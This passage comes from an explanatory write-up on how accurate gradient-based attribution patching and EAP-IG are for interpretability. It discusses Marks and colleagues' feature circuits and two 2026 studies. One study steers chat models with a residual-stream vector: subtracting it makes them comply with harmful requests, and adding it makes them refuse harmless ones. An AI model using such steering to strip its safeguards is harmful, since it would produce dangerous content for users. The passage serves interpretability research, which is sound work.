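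Marks and colleagues compared the estimates with exact effects. They found that the estimates were accurate for most features and for the error terms $\epsilon$, but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream.

Nanda had seen failures in the same parts of GPT-2 Small and attributed them to the size of the patches, which replaced whole vectors. Patching a single feature usually makes a much smaller change, so size may not be the full explanation. Early activations mostly identify the token, and many layers follow them. Either fact could make the effect of changing one feature less linear. Large patches could still be part of the problem if a few features make up most of an early activation, or if the error terms account for many of the failures.

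Because of these errors, Marks and colleagues switched to averaging gradients at ten points between the clean and noise activations, which was much more accurate in the early layers. This was practical because the model was small. Their best-known results therefore don't depend on plain attribution patching. These include circuits with fewer than 100 nodes, counting both features and error terms, that explain most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement.

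Those results also don't test the early layers. When Marks and colleagues measured how well a circuit reproduces the model, they left out everything before layer 2, because early features often respond to particular words that don't appear in the test prompts.

### Checks in two studies from 2026

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used edge estimates to study refusal in three chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a certain vector to the residual stream makes these models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes them comply with harmful ones. They compared the same text with and without this steering, rather than a clean prompt and a noise prompt. The metric was the logit of the steered model's preferred token minus the logit of the unsteered model's preferred token.

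They used EAP-IG with ten steps, computing gradients as the steering grew stronger. Exact patching was impractical because Qwen 3 8B has 195,865 edges from the steered layer onward and its data set had 358 responses. Even one run per edge for each response would take about 70 million runs.

Cheng and colleagues checked whole circuits instead of individual edges. Keeping the top 8% to 11% of edges and returning the rest to their unsteered activations preserved at least 85% of the steering effect. The edges outside the circuit had almost no effect by themselves, and random circuits of twice the size preserved less than 10%. These exact interventions show that the edges selected using the estimates form a good set, but they don't verify the scores of individual edges.

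Almost none of the highest-scoring edges led to queries or keys, which suggests that little of steering's effect comes from changing where the heads attend. But gradient estimates are especially likely to miss effects on queries and keys, because of saturated attention, so the pattern could have been an error in the method. Averaging gradients reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, so the finding needed a more direct check.

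Cheng and colleagues therefore steered the models while holding every attention weight at its unsteered value. This lowered steering success by 9 percentage points on average, compared with 64 points when they fixed the value vectors instead. The estimates were right about the overall pattern, but attention weights still had some effect, since fixing them lowered success by as much as 15 points in Llama 3.2 3B on harmful requests. This check took one extra forward pass for each generated token and didn't use gradients.

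*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) measured the effects of steering along and ablating individual features in GPT-2 and Gemma models, and compared them with gradient estimates. It also compared the estimates with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from the activations. In about a third of the cases selected by one of the scores it studied, the gradient estimate for ablating a feature was not negligible, but the probe implied little or no change. A probe can miss an effect if the ablation changes only token positions that the probe doesn't read.
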